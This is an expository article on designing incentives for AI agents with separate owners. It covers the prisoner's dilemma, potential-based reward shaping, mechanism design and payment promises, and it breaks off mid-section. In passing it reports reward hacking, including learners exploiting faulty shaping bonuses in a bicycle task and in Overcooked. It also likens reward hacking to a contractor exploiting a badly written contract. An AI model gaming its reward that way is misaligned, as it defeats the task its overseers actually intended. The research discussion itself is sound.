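# Designing incentives for AI agents that belong to independent owners

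## What a designer can and cannot change when agents have different owners

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as booking, buying, bidding or negotiating, for a person or an organisation. Incentive design is the study of how to get a good joint result from parties who each pursue their own ends, by changing what they stand to gain or lose. Economists developed it for people and firms, and computer scientists have adopted it as programs do more of the booking and bidding. It is difficult to apply to AI agents with different owners because no single designer can decide what every agent will try to achieve, as a laboratory does when it trains ten agents for one job.

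Personal agents are the clearest case of agents with different owners. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI has opened its Dots agents, which complete tasks on a user's computer unprompted, to more of its subscribers. An assistant like this could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many agents interact.

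The *owner* of an agent is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The owner sets, or can change, the agent's *objective*, which is whatever its training or instructions direct it to maximise. A *designer* wants a certain collective outcome, such as reservations that correspond to actual diners, and can add incentives or rules but does not own the agents. An *incentive* is a payment or penalty that depends on something the designer can observe and is added to what an agent or its owner would otherwise receive. In machine learning, *reward* is the number a learning program receives after each action and tries to maximise over time. People also use "reward" loosely to mean money, which causes a good deal of confusion.

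### The prisoner's dilemma and its vocabulary

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
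| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for the row player in both cases, so it is a *dominant strategy*, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. The column player faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

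Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. The game is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. For the diners, cooperating means holding one table and defecting means holding six.

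An agent cannot escape this problem by getting better at pursuing its own payoff. Hammond and colleagues describe a dissenting view, in which two agents built on the same model might each reason that the other will choose as it does, and therefore cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and a designer can hardly count on it.

Most of what agents do takes more than one step, and the standard model of a single agent doing this is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward at each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for acting in each state, and the agent looks for one with the largest expected return, meaning the discounted sum of its rewards. A *Markov game* extends this to several agents with two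 changes, which Garrido-Merchán (2026) sets out symbol by symbol in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. The action becomes a joint action with one component per agent, and the reward becomes a list, so that agent *i* collects R*ᵢ*(s, a, s′) when joint action a moves the world from state s to state s′. Every agent's return now depends on every agent's policy. The prisoner's dilemma is about the smallest Markov game, with one state and one step.

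### When one owner holds all the rewards

The most important feature of such a game is how the agents' rewards relate to one another. If every agent receives the same reward, the agents form a team, and a central planner can treat the whole game as a single Markov decision process over joint actions. If the rewards have no fixed relation to one another, the game is "general-sum". Garrido-Merchán classifies every system whose agents have separate owners as general-sum.

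Someone who owns all the agents can turn a general-sum game into a team game by changing a line of code. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the owner can train both players on the sum of their payoffs. Each then receives 4 when both cooperate, 3 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating now adds 1 to an agent's reward whatever the other agent does, so it is the dominant strategy. The change involves no payments and only bases the agents' rewards on the total, which the owner cared about all along.

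Even an owner who controls a whole team of agents may have trouble training them. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents share one payoff and can match on three actions, worth 10, 6 and 4, with a penalty of 20 if one picks the first action and the other picks the second. While the partner is still exploring at random, the three actions are worth −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 on average. Agents that learn separately from these averages settle on the match worth 4, though a central controller would immediately find the one worth 10. The known remedies, such as starting with optimistic estimates or discarding the worst early results, change the learning program, and the owner can apply them to every agent.

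Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma belong to different owners, and a designer persuades one owner to train their agent on the sum of both payoffs. That agent cooperates, but the other still defects. The first owner receives 0 instead of the 1 they would have received if their agent had defected, so they have good reason to restore the old objective. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that interventions that rely on modifying the agents' objectives, or on having all of them use the same learning algorithm, are unlikely to help if private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently.

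The argument assumes that owners are free to revert changes to their agents, so it is weaker when that freedom is limited or when owners don't want to use it. Hammond and colleagues mention a case of each. Developers might make agents less vengeful, or less biased towards zero-sum thinking, through their data and training, and customers who use an off-the-shelf agent would presumably inherit the result. In some games, all owners are also guaranteed to do at least as well by instructing their agents to pursue something other than their true objectives. Both options are useful, but they give a designer far less control than writing each agent's reward would.

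*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar line between "vertical" and "horizontal" coordination. Vertical problems arise between a human and a machine that should do what that human wants. Horizontal problems arise between several humans whose preferences all count, and the paper takes their fundamental preferences as given. Solving the vertical problems does not solve the horizontal ones, because perfectly obedient agents can still lead their owners into a social dilemma. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows that in some games with two players and two actions, the owners' welfare at the only Nash equilibrium falls arbitrarily far below what they could have had, even though each agent shares its owner's preferences exactly and always responds optimally.

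### Training signals, payoffs and rules

Sourbut and colleagues write two payoff tables for every game of this sort, one for the agents and one for the owners. This helps because "changing the reward" can mean three operations, which change different tables.

Editing a training signal, known as *reward shaping*, changes only the agents' table. It adds terms to a learner's reward to change what it learns or how fast. It requires access to the training process and costs almost nothing. For any given set of actions, the owner still receives the same real-world payoff, so an owner will reverse an edit that makes the agent act against the owner's interest.

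Paying people changes the owners' table. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a clean formal version. A leader faces several followers, each with its own decision process and its own original reward R̄*ᵢ*(s, a). The leader may add a side payment x*ᵢ*(s, a), which can never be negative, so that follower *i* maximises

R*ᵢ*(s, a) = R̄*ᵢ*(s, a) + x*ᵢ*(s, a).

The leader cannot change a follower's original reward, because it belongs to the follower. The leader maximises the value it gets from the followers' joint behaviour minus w·C(x), where C(x) is the cost of the payments and w is a weight on that cost. Subtracting this cost distinguishes the problem from training a team.

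In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of slightly more than 1 for cooperating makes cooperation dominant, because it then earns more than 3 against a cooperator and more than 1 against a defector. If both owners cooperate, the designer pays slightly more than 2 in total, but cooperation raises the owners' joint payoff by only 2. A designer who wants the good outcome for its own sake may still think the bonus worth paying, but one who only compares its outlay with the owners' gain will not.

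The model of Wei and colleagues makes the leader's task easier than it would be in most real settings. One follower's actions never affect another's situation, which rules out social dilemmas among the followers. The algorithm treats the followers' decision processes as known. The formulation also assumes that a follower that is indifferent between two actions picks the one the leader prefers.

Changing the rules changes which outcomes are possible. For example, a platform could complete an exchange only when both sides have delivered, and otherwise give each side the 1 they would have got from mutual defection. Neither side can then get 3 or 0. Cooperating yields 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defecting yields 1 in both cases, so cooperation is dominant and the platform pays nothing. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however, because a player who switches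 to cooperating alone gains nothing, so two owners who distrust each other could keep defecting. The operator of an agent marketplace can impose a rule like this, but an outsider who can only promise payments cannot.

### Reward design as mechanism design

*Mechanism design* is the economists' term for choosing rules so that self-interested parties produce a desired outcome. A *mechanism* is the rules that turn reports and actions into outcomes and payments. Garrido-Merchán argues that writing a reward function is the same activity from a different perspective, and gives a dictionary between the two fields. Its main entries are as follows.

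| Reward design | Mechanism design | What both describe |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function and environment rules | Mechanism | The game the designer writes |
| Specification | Social choice function | What the designer wants to happen |
| Policy that is optimal for the reward | Equilibrium | What the agents do in response |
| Shaped reward term | Transfer | A number the designer may add |
| Reward hacking | Failure of incentive compatibility | Gaming the rules pays better than honest play |
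| Agent stays in the pool | Individual rationality | Taking part is no worse than staying out |

Garrido-Merchán holds that the correspondence is exact with one agent. The designer commits to a reward function, the agent's optimal policy is its best response, and the designer's task is to pick rewards for which that response is the intended behaviour. Garrido-Merchán compares an agent that hacks its reward to a contractor responding to a badly written contract, which makes reward hacking look less like a malfunction. With several agents, the response is an equilibrium, and there may be more than one, so the designer has to worry about which one the agents will reach.

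The road toll is the most instructive entry in the dictionary for separately owned agents. Suppose traffic can take either of two links. The first always costs a traveller 1, and the second costs x, the share of traffic that uses it. The second link never costs more than the first, so everybody takes it, x rises to 1 and the average cost is 1. A planner would split the traffic in half, for an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. A toll of x on the second link raises its total cost to 2x, so travellers switch to the first link until 2x = 1, which leaves half on each. The toll shifts the equilibrium to the planner's split without changing anyone's preferences or software.

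A transfer is somebody's money, whereas a shaped reward term is only a number in a program. The dictionary's table doesn't show this difference, because it lists both as "a number the designer may add". In the toll example, the money comes from the travellers' owners. After the reform, a traveller on the tolled link has a delay of ½ and pays a toll of ½, while a traveller on the other link has a delay of 1. Delay and toll therefore add up to 1 for every traveller, the same total as before the reform. The whole gain is the toll revenue, so unless the designer returns it, no owner has any reason to welcome the scheme.

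### What the designer needs, and what it pays

A designer who cannot rewrite agents' objectives must be able to observe what the agents do. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) lists three conditions that an incentive for a personal agent must meet. First, it must be a quantity that one party can set and the agent can observe when it decides. Second, it must depend on verified outcomes, because an agent rewarded for its own reports does best by always reporting success. Third, it must enter the agent's payoff or its set of possible actions. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 checkable tasks, wording about incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources the agent could use raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The study covered one owner with its own agent. An outside designer has more difficulty meeting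 the third condition, because the payment goes to the owner, who must then decide to change what the agent pursues.

Observing behaviour gives the designer only part of the information needed to set incentives. The toll of x works because it tracks congestion. If the designer had guessed and set a flat toll of 1, nobody would have used the congestible link, and the average cost would have gone back to 1, the same as with no toll. An incentive of the wrong size distorts behaviour in a new direction, and the designer bears the resulting loss as well. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) assumes a designer who knows neither the agents' preferences nor which actions they can execute, and who commits to a schedule of rewards that depends on what the agents report about themselves.

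The owners also have to believe the offer. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a party that can bind itself in advance earns 3.5 instead of 2, but only if the other side can observe the commitment. The designer needs either the funds or the enforcement power to back the promise. Like the bonus, a fine of slightly more than 1 for defecting fixes the prisoner's dilemma, and when it works the designer neither pays nor collects anything.

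A voluntary scheme of fines must satisfy the *participation constraint*, meaning that each owner must do at least as well by joining as by staying out. An owner who stays out but can still deal with members earns 3 by defecting while they cooperate, but would earn only 2 by joining. Fines therefore work only if the designer can stop outsiders from dealing with members or can make joining compulsory.

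Owners who stay may manipulate the scheme by giving their own agents false figures. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study owners who give their private figures to *no-regret learners*, programs whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If two firms with production costs of ½ per unit sell into one market, where the price is 1 minus total output, and both are truthful, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If only one firm tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent produces less, and the misreporting firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms misreport, they end up declaring costs of 2/5, producing 1/5 each, and earning 1/50 each, less than if both had been truthful.

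An owner with a dominant strategy can still gain by misleading its own agent. Kolumbus and Nisan describe a game in which such an owner can raise its payoff from 2 towards 3.5 this way, because the other agent adapts to the behaviour it observes. This works only when the rival's best action depends on what the owner's agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma neither owner can profit from it, because a truthfully instructed rival agent learns to defect regardless of what the other agent does. Neither owner can profit from it once a bonus has made cooperation dominant for both, so a designer that can afford to make cooperation dominant for every owner has good reason to do so.

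## Reward shaping that leaves the best strategy unchanged

*Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is a family of edits to an agent's rewards that leave its best strategy unchanged. Owners therefore have little reason to reverse these edits.

Designers shape rewards because the rewards that matter often arrive late. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives the example of a soccer player who gets credit only when somebody scores, and so learns slowly which earlier moves helped. Designers can add bonuses for intermediate progress, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. When Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, it learned to ride in circles because it earned a bonus for moving towards the goal and was not penalized for moving away.

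### How the added terms cancel

Potential-based shaping fixes the bicycle problem by charging for every retreat. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that look more promising. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the training program adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a rider who goes round in a circle ends with a total bonus of zero.

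Over three steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₀₊₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)],

where s₀₊₁ is simply s₁, the state after the first step. The γΦ(s₁) gained on the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) charged on the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. After N steps the remainder is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), however the agent got there.

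The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it always starts in s₀. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. This is the *sufficiency* half of the theorem, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves it this way. The result holds for any original rewards and any probabilities of moving between states.

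*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that, in tasks that end, shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged if the potential is also set to zero wherever a run stops. This includes runs that the programmer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. Without this condition, suppose an agent can finish in a state with a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ close to 1, the shaped rewards are about 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to pick the ending with no real reward. This happens because shaping subtracts a state's potential only when the agent leaves that state, and the agent never leaves its final state.

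The *necessity* half of the theorem is that no other kind of added term leaves the best strategy unchanged in every environment. Suppose a term adds 1 in total along a direct route and 3 along a detour to the same end. If the real reward is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the direct route is better, but after shaping it is worth 2 and the detour is worth 3. Lu and colleagues, following Ng, Harada and Russell, build such a counterexample for any term that isn't potential-based. Jenner and colleagues show that necessity holds even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided the agent could in principle choose between any two next states that remain possible.

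A designer who doesn't know the environment needs potential-based shaping to guarantee that the best strategy stays the same. In a known game, other bonuses can also leave it unchanged. For example, a bonus of ½ for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is not potential-based, but defecting still earns ½ more than cooperating, so it remains the dominant strategy.

A good potential can greatly speed up learning. The ideal potential for each state is the return an agent could expect from that state under optimal play, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead. Computing that return requires a full model of the environment, as Lu and colleagues point out, so in practice designers approximate it.

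Many learning programs use *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2011) proved that adding F during training produces the same updates as starting the table at Φ and adding nothing. A fixed potential therefore acts as a set of initial estimates, which the program then corrects from experience.

### Several learners and several equilibria

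Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extend the sufficiency result to Markov games in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Checking for a Nash equilibrium means holding the other agents' policies fixed and comparing the returns from each policy that agent *i* could adopt. Shaping shifts all of those returns by the same −Φ(s₀), so their ranking doesn't change, and the Nash equilibria stay the same however many agents receive shaping. Lu and colleagues allow each agent its own potential and also prove necessity for these games.

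Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. A lone Q-learner that explores enough will eventually find an optimal policy, so a bad potential function only delays it. With several learners, each agent's early behaviour alters what the others experience, so the group can settle on a different equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrate this with a two-agent coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch, where the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Choosing different actions is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better switching to the safe branch.

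The experimenters ran each version 100 times. In 72% of the runs without shaping, the agents settled on the outcome worth 10. Potentials that favoured matching raised this share to 100%. Potentials that favoured miscoordination lowered it to 0%, but the agents settled on the safe branch and never on miscoordination. Only ordinary bonuses, with no deduction for leaving a state, made them miscoordinate consistently.

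Grześ shows that this protection also depends on how the game ends. If play stops as soon as the agents miscoordinate and that final state has a large enough potential, miscoordination becomes a new equilibrium.

The potentials need not stay fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, use

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. The program must subtract the potential that a state had when the agent entered it, rather than its current value. The terms then cancel as before, even if the potentials never settle down. Wiewiora's equivalence fails here, since a table filled in before training cannot anticipate later changes.

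To test the result, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents potentials drawn at random throughout training. A single agent in a maze still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, but more slowly than an unshaped agent. In a version of the coordination game with a safe branch worth 5, unshaped pairs learned the best outcome less than 10% of the time, and randomly shaped pairs learned it more often. The random potentials contained no useful knowledge about the game but helped by changing how the agents explored. This suggests that a designer may find it hard to predict which equilibrium a given potential will favour.

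### Shaping the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has one state in which the players choose, s₀, followed by the end of the game, where the potential must be zero. The shaping term is therefore

F = γ × 0 − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

for both actions. If Φ(s₀) is −4, for example, each player receives an extra 4 in every cell of the table. Cooperating now earns 6 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, while defecting earns 7 and 5. Defection is still better by 1 in both cases, and no other choice of Φ(s₀) would change that.

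A designer could get cooperation by breaking the rule about endings. If γ is 1 and the game ends in a state with a potential of 1.5 whenever a player has cooperated, cooperation becomes dominant for that player's learning program, but only because the shaping now amounts to a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating.

Shaping can help more when the same players meet repeatedly, because cooperation can then already be an equilibrium. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one player defects alone. Their Pavlov strategy cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. If both players follow Pavlov but one deviates by defecting once, that player gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, when both defect. With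 a discount factor of 0.9, the deviation changes the player's discounted total by 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the player does better by cooperating.

Babes and colleagues took their potentials from the returns that two Pavlov players would earn, which are 30 after a round in which the players made the same choice and 28 after a round in which they differed. They gave this shaping to one Q-learner and paired it with an unshaped one for 40,000 rounds, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. Shaping mostly improved runs that would otherwise have gone badly. At the 25th percentile of runs, the shaped learner averaged 2.25 per round near the end, compared with 1.51 for an unshaped learner in the same position. The medians were almost identical, at 2.79 and 2.78.

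The same shaped learner exploited an opponent that always cooperated, earning nearly 4 per round, just as an unshaped learner did. Its potentials had helped it find mutual cooperation where that was an equilibrium, but they did not give it a lasting preference for cooperating. The method was also sensitive to how fast the two agents learned.

### What an owner can accept

Babes and colleagues call shaping rewards "imaginary rewards", a useful term when agents have separate owners, because an owner cannot spend them and cares about the real payoffs. Potential-based shaping leaves the agent's best response to any fixed behaviour by others unchanged, so the owner can accept it as advice without giving up its objective. For instance, a marketplace operator could publish potentials for its trading environment, and owners might use them to train their agents faster.

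The advice can still be bad. Misleading potentials slowed the agent in the maze and led the pairs in the coordination game to receive 9 instead of 10. Where owners prefer different equilibria, whoever supplies the potentials might choose them to favour its own side. An owner therefore has reason to care about the quality and source of the advice, even though it cannot make a dominated action optimal.

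Owners can also check part of the guarantee themselves. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based terms have the same discounted total along any two routes with the same start, end and length. If an owner finds two such routes with different totals, the term is not potential-based. The owner should separately confirm that the potential is zero wherever a run ends.

Shaping that changes the equilibrium can give an owner a reason to remove it. Suppose a designer adds 1.5 to an agent's training signal for cooperating in the one-step prisoner's dilemma. If the agent then cooperates, its owner loses 1 in real payoff whatever the other player does, so the owner would do better to remove the term. If the designer instead pays the owner the 1.5, the owner gains 0.5 from cooperating either way and has reason to keep the term. To remove a social dilemma for independent owners, the designer has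 to change real payoffs, by making payments or changing the rules.

### Methods that assume control of the objective

Several popular methods for making agents cooperate change the equilibrium by changing what the agents pursue. *Difference rewards* give each agent the team's total payoff minus what the total would have been if that agent had taken some default action. In the prisoner's dilemma with defection as the default, an agent gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other agent does. Difference rewards make each agent's contribution easier to detect than a shared team reward would.

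*Prosocial rewards* add a fraction w of the other agent's payoff to the agent's own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperation is dominant once w exceeds ½.

*Inequity aversion* lowers an agent's reward when outcomes are unequal. The usual formula subtracts α times the amount by which the agent is behind and β times the amount by which it is ahead. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 3 − 3β, which is less than the 2 from cooperating if β exceeds ⅓. Against a defector, however, cooperating is worth −3α and defecting is worth 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation.

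In a one-step prisoner's dilemma, separate owners have the same reason to remove any of these terms as they have to remove unpaid shaping. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* rules out training on a global reward partly because self-interested parties may not adopt it.

Games where the difficulty is coordination rather than temptation are an exception. In a *stag hunt*, two players do best by hunting together, but hunting alone yields little and foraging is safe. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria, and learners tend to drift towards foraging because neither can count on the other to hunt. In *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) consider a designer who controls only one agent, and prove that in the simple version of the game, making that agent prosocial can improve the chance that both end up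 hunting. In simulations of more complicated games of the same kind, a single prosocial agent could also help both reach the better equilibrium.

An owner might therefore choose a prosocial objective out of self-interest. The benefit depends on the game, and the owner needs to know that it faces a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### Reward programs written by a language model

In practice, most shaping uses simple bonuses for events. These bonuses are not derived from a potential, so they may change the best strategy. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) try to find and fix the faults in such bonuses. Their main test uses Overcooked, a game in which two simulated chefs prepare soup. A counter separates the chefs, so one must pass ingredients to the other. Delivering a soup earns a reward of 20, but only if the soup contains three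 onions.

The game's built-in shaping gives a chef a reward of 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even if nobody can use the soup. Agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None was valid, and 386 contained a single onion.

Urgun and Gungor measure such incentives directly by replaying a recorded state in the simulator twice, once with a chef acting and once with the same chef standing still, and comparing the rewards. If the chef earns more by picking up a useless soup than by doing nothing, the reward is faulty. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, receives these measurements and rewrites the reward program. Urgun and Gungor then train agents on each candidate program and keep the one whose agents score highest on the task.

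During development, a reward that only penalised useless actions left the score at zero. The score rose to 110.7 after the model also gave both chefs credit for useful ingredient placements, and to 128.7 after further corrections, including credit for the supplier when a chef picked up a valid soup. In fresh training runs, the selected program averaged 87.2, against 65.6 for a hand-written reward and 37.3 for a program the same language model wrote without the measurements. Each average comes from only five runs, and the uncertainty range for the gain over the hand-written reward includes zero. The selected program also had the highest average in a second kitchen and in a foraging game.

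The clearest result came from changing how the agents split the reward. Under the selected program, the cook received 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 when the cook put an ingredient in the pot. Urgun and Gungor trained new agents with all 6 going to the cook, which left the team's total reward unchanged. The supplier largely stopped supplying, useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the average score fell to 0.4.

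Several assumptions behind this procedure fail when the agents have separate owners. Urgun and Gungor train both chefs with the same learning program and write both of their rewards, but an outside designer can do neither. Urgun and Gungor also choose between candidates by a single task score, while independent owners may disagree about what counts as a good result. Finally, they can move 1.5 of credit from cook to supplier by editing a line of code. If the chefs had different owners, the cook's owner would have to pay for that change, or the designer would have to find the money.

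The measurement could also be applied to real incentives. Before offering a schedule of payments, a designer could compare what an owner would earn from a useful action and from a useless one. The comparison would need to include the owner's original payoff, which Urgun and Gungor can read directly from their simulator. An outside designer would have to estimate that payoff or ask the owner, who may have reason to misreport it.

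## Promising payments without control of the rules

A designer with no access to the agents' training and no authority over the rules can still promise money. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) work out what promises alone can achieve and what they cost, developing an idea they first presented in 2003. Their designer can only commit to payments of zero or more that depend on what all the players do. It cannot change the game, forbid an action or collect a fine. A network manager who cannot change the communication protocol is in this position, as is a broker who cannot change an auctioneer's rules.

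The scheme assumes that the designer observes the players' actions and that the players believe it will pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz's only other assumption about the players is that none of them uses a *dominated* strategy, one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Players don't have to predict each other or find an equilibrium. The designer succeeds if, given its promises, every combination of undominated strategies leads to an outcome it wants, and *k* is the most it then has to pay. A player here is an owner together with an agent that faithfully pursues the owner's payoff, including any promised money.

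### Two promises that cost nothing

In Monderer and Tennenholtz's main example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent that has a provider to itself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much.

| | Second agent: fast | Second agent: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **First agent: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

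Both outcomes in which the agents choose different providers are equilibria, each with a total payoff of 10. But each agent would rather be the one on the fast provider, and if both choose it, they get only 3 each.

The designer promises the first agent 10 if both choose fast, and promises the second agent 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now the first agent's dominant strategy, because it yields 13 rather than 4 if the second agent chooses fast, and 6 rather than 2 if the second chooses slow. Slow is the second agent's dominant strategy, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the first agent chooses fast, and 12 rather than 6 if the first chooses slow. The first agent therefore takes the fast provider and the second takes the slow one, so neither condition for payment is met and the designer pays nothing.

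Smaller promises would also work. Anything above 1 is enough for the first agent and anything above 4 for the second. A larger promise can work even if the agents doubt they will be paid, since an agent that sees only an even chance of payment will value a promise of 10 at 5. However, it also gives the agents a reason to collude. With promises of 10, two agents that both choose fast collect 16 in total, compared with 10 when they choose different providers, and they could agree to share the extra 6. *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011), which extends the model, assumes that players do not collude. A designer who doubts this could promise the first agent 3 and the second 5, because the pair would then never collect more than 9 by sharing a provider.

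The promises also determine which agent gets the better provider. To be fair, the designer could toss a coin before making them, which gives each agent 5 on average. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a more general result. If a trusted device draws a joint plan at random and tells each player its part, the designer can get the players to follow the plan without paying anything, provided no player gains by ignoring its instruction.

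Promises that the designer never has to pay out work like insurance, and they suit games in which players hold back because they distrust each other. Take a stag hunt in which two hunters get 4 each, a forager always gets 3 and a lone hunter gets 0. If the designer promises 3.5 to anybody who hunts alone, hunting yields 4 against a hunter and 3.5 against a forager, so both players hunt and the designer pays nothing. The promises cost nothing only if the players reliably choose their dominant strategies, and learners that still explore will trigger some payments.

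### The price of an outcome

To find the cost of any single outcome, let z be the outcome the designer wants, zᵢ player i's part in it, z₋ᵢ the other players' parts, and Uᵢ player i's original payoff. The designer should never pay player i for an action other than zᵢ, because that would make zᵢ less attractive by comparison.

If all the others play their parts, the payment to player i must cover the most that i could gain by deviating alone. If somebody else deviates, the designer can promise player i as much as it takes to make zᵢ the better choice. These promises cost nothing, because every player has a dominant strategy of playing its part and the situation never arises. The total cost is therefore

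k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where xᵢ ranges over all of player i's actions, including zᵢ. The formula holds for any finite game in which every player has at least two actions.

No term in the sum can be negative, and all of them are zero exactly when no player gains by deviating alone. An outcome therefore costs nothing if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation costs the designer 1 per player, or 2 in total. The designer could promise 1 to each player if both cooperate, and 2 to a player who cooperates against a defector. A player then gets 3 from either choice if the other cooperates, and gets 2 from cooperating rather than 1 from defecting if the other defects.

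The earlier flat bonus of slightly more than 1 costs almost the same, and by the formula, no set of promises can cost less than 2. The designer has to pay this each time the game is played as a separate encounter, because the players are tempted to defect each time. The cost also grows with the number of players. If 1,000 owners could each gain 1 by defecting while the rest cooperate, getting them all to cooperate costs 1,000 a round.

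A designer who will accept any of several outcomes can sometimes pay much less than one who requires a specific outcome. Eidenbenz and colleagues describe a game with four acceptable outcomes. Securing a particular one costs 11, but ensuring that the players reach any of the four costs only 2.

### When a payment is worth making

A payment is a transfer from the designer to the players, so it does not in itself reduce their combined payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 2 that the designer pays for cooperation goes to the players, and the three parties together still gain the full 2 that cooperation adds.

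But raising the money may waste resources. For example, a tax or platform fee can discourage trades that would have benefited both sides. If each unit of money raised wastes λ units of value, the net gain is the rise in the players' original payoffs minus λk. For the prisoner's dilemma, this is 2 − 2λ, so the waste cancels the gain only when λ reaches 1.

A private company may instead count the money it pays to other people's agents as a complete loss. Eidenbenz and colleagues define *leverage* as the rise in the players' original payoffs minus the designer's payments. This is the same calculation with λ = 1, so the leverage of mutual cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma is zero.

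Leverage can be positive in other versions of the game. In one example from Eidenbenz and colleagues, the police question two of Al Capone's robbers separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves four. Each robber does better by testifying whatever the other does, so both testify and serve six years in total.

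Capone promises each robber money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, and money worth two years to a robber who stays silent but is betrayed. Staying silent becomes each robber's dominant strategy, and the total sentence falls from six years to two. Capone pays the equivalent of two years to save four, so his leverage is two.

### Promises that make things worse

A free promise can also steer players into a bad equilibrium. Eidenbenz and colleagues give the robbers a third option, a full confession, which sends both to prison for four years whatever the other does. Neither robber would normally choose it, because testifying is never worse and sometimes much better.

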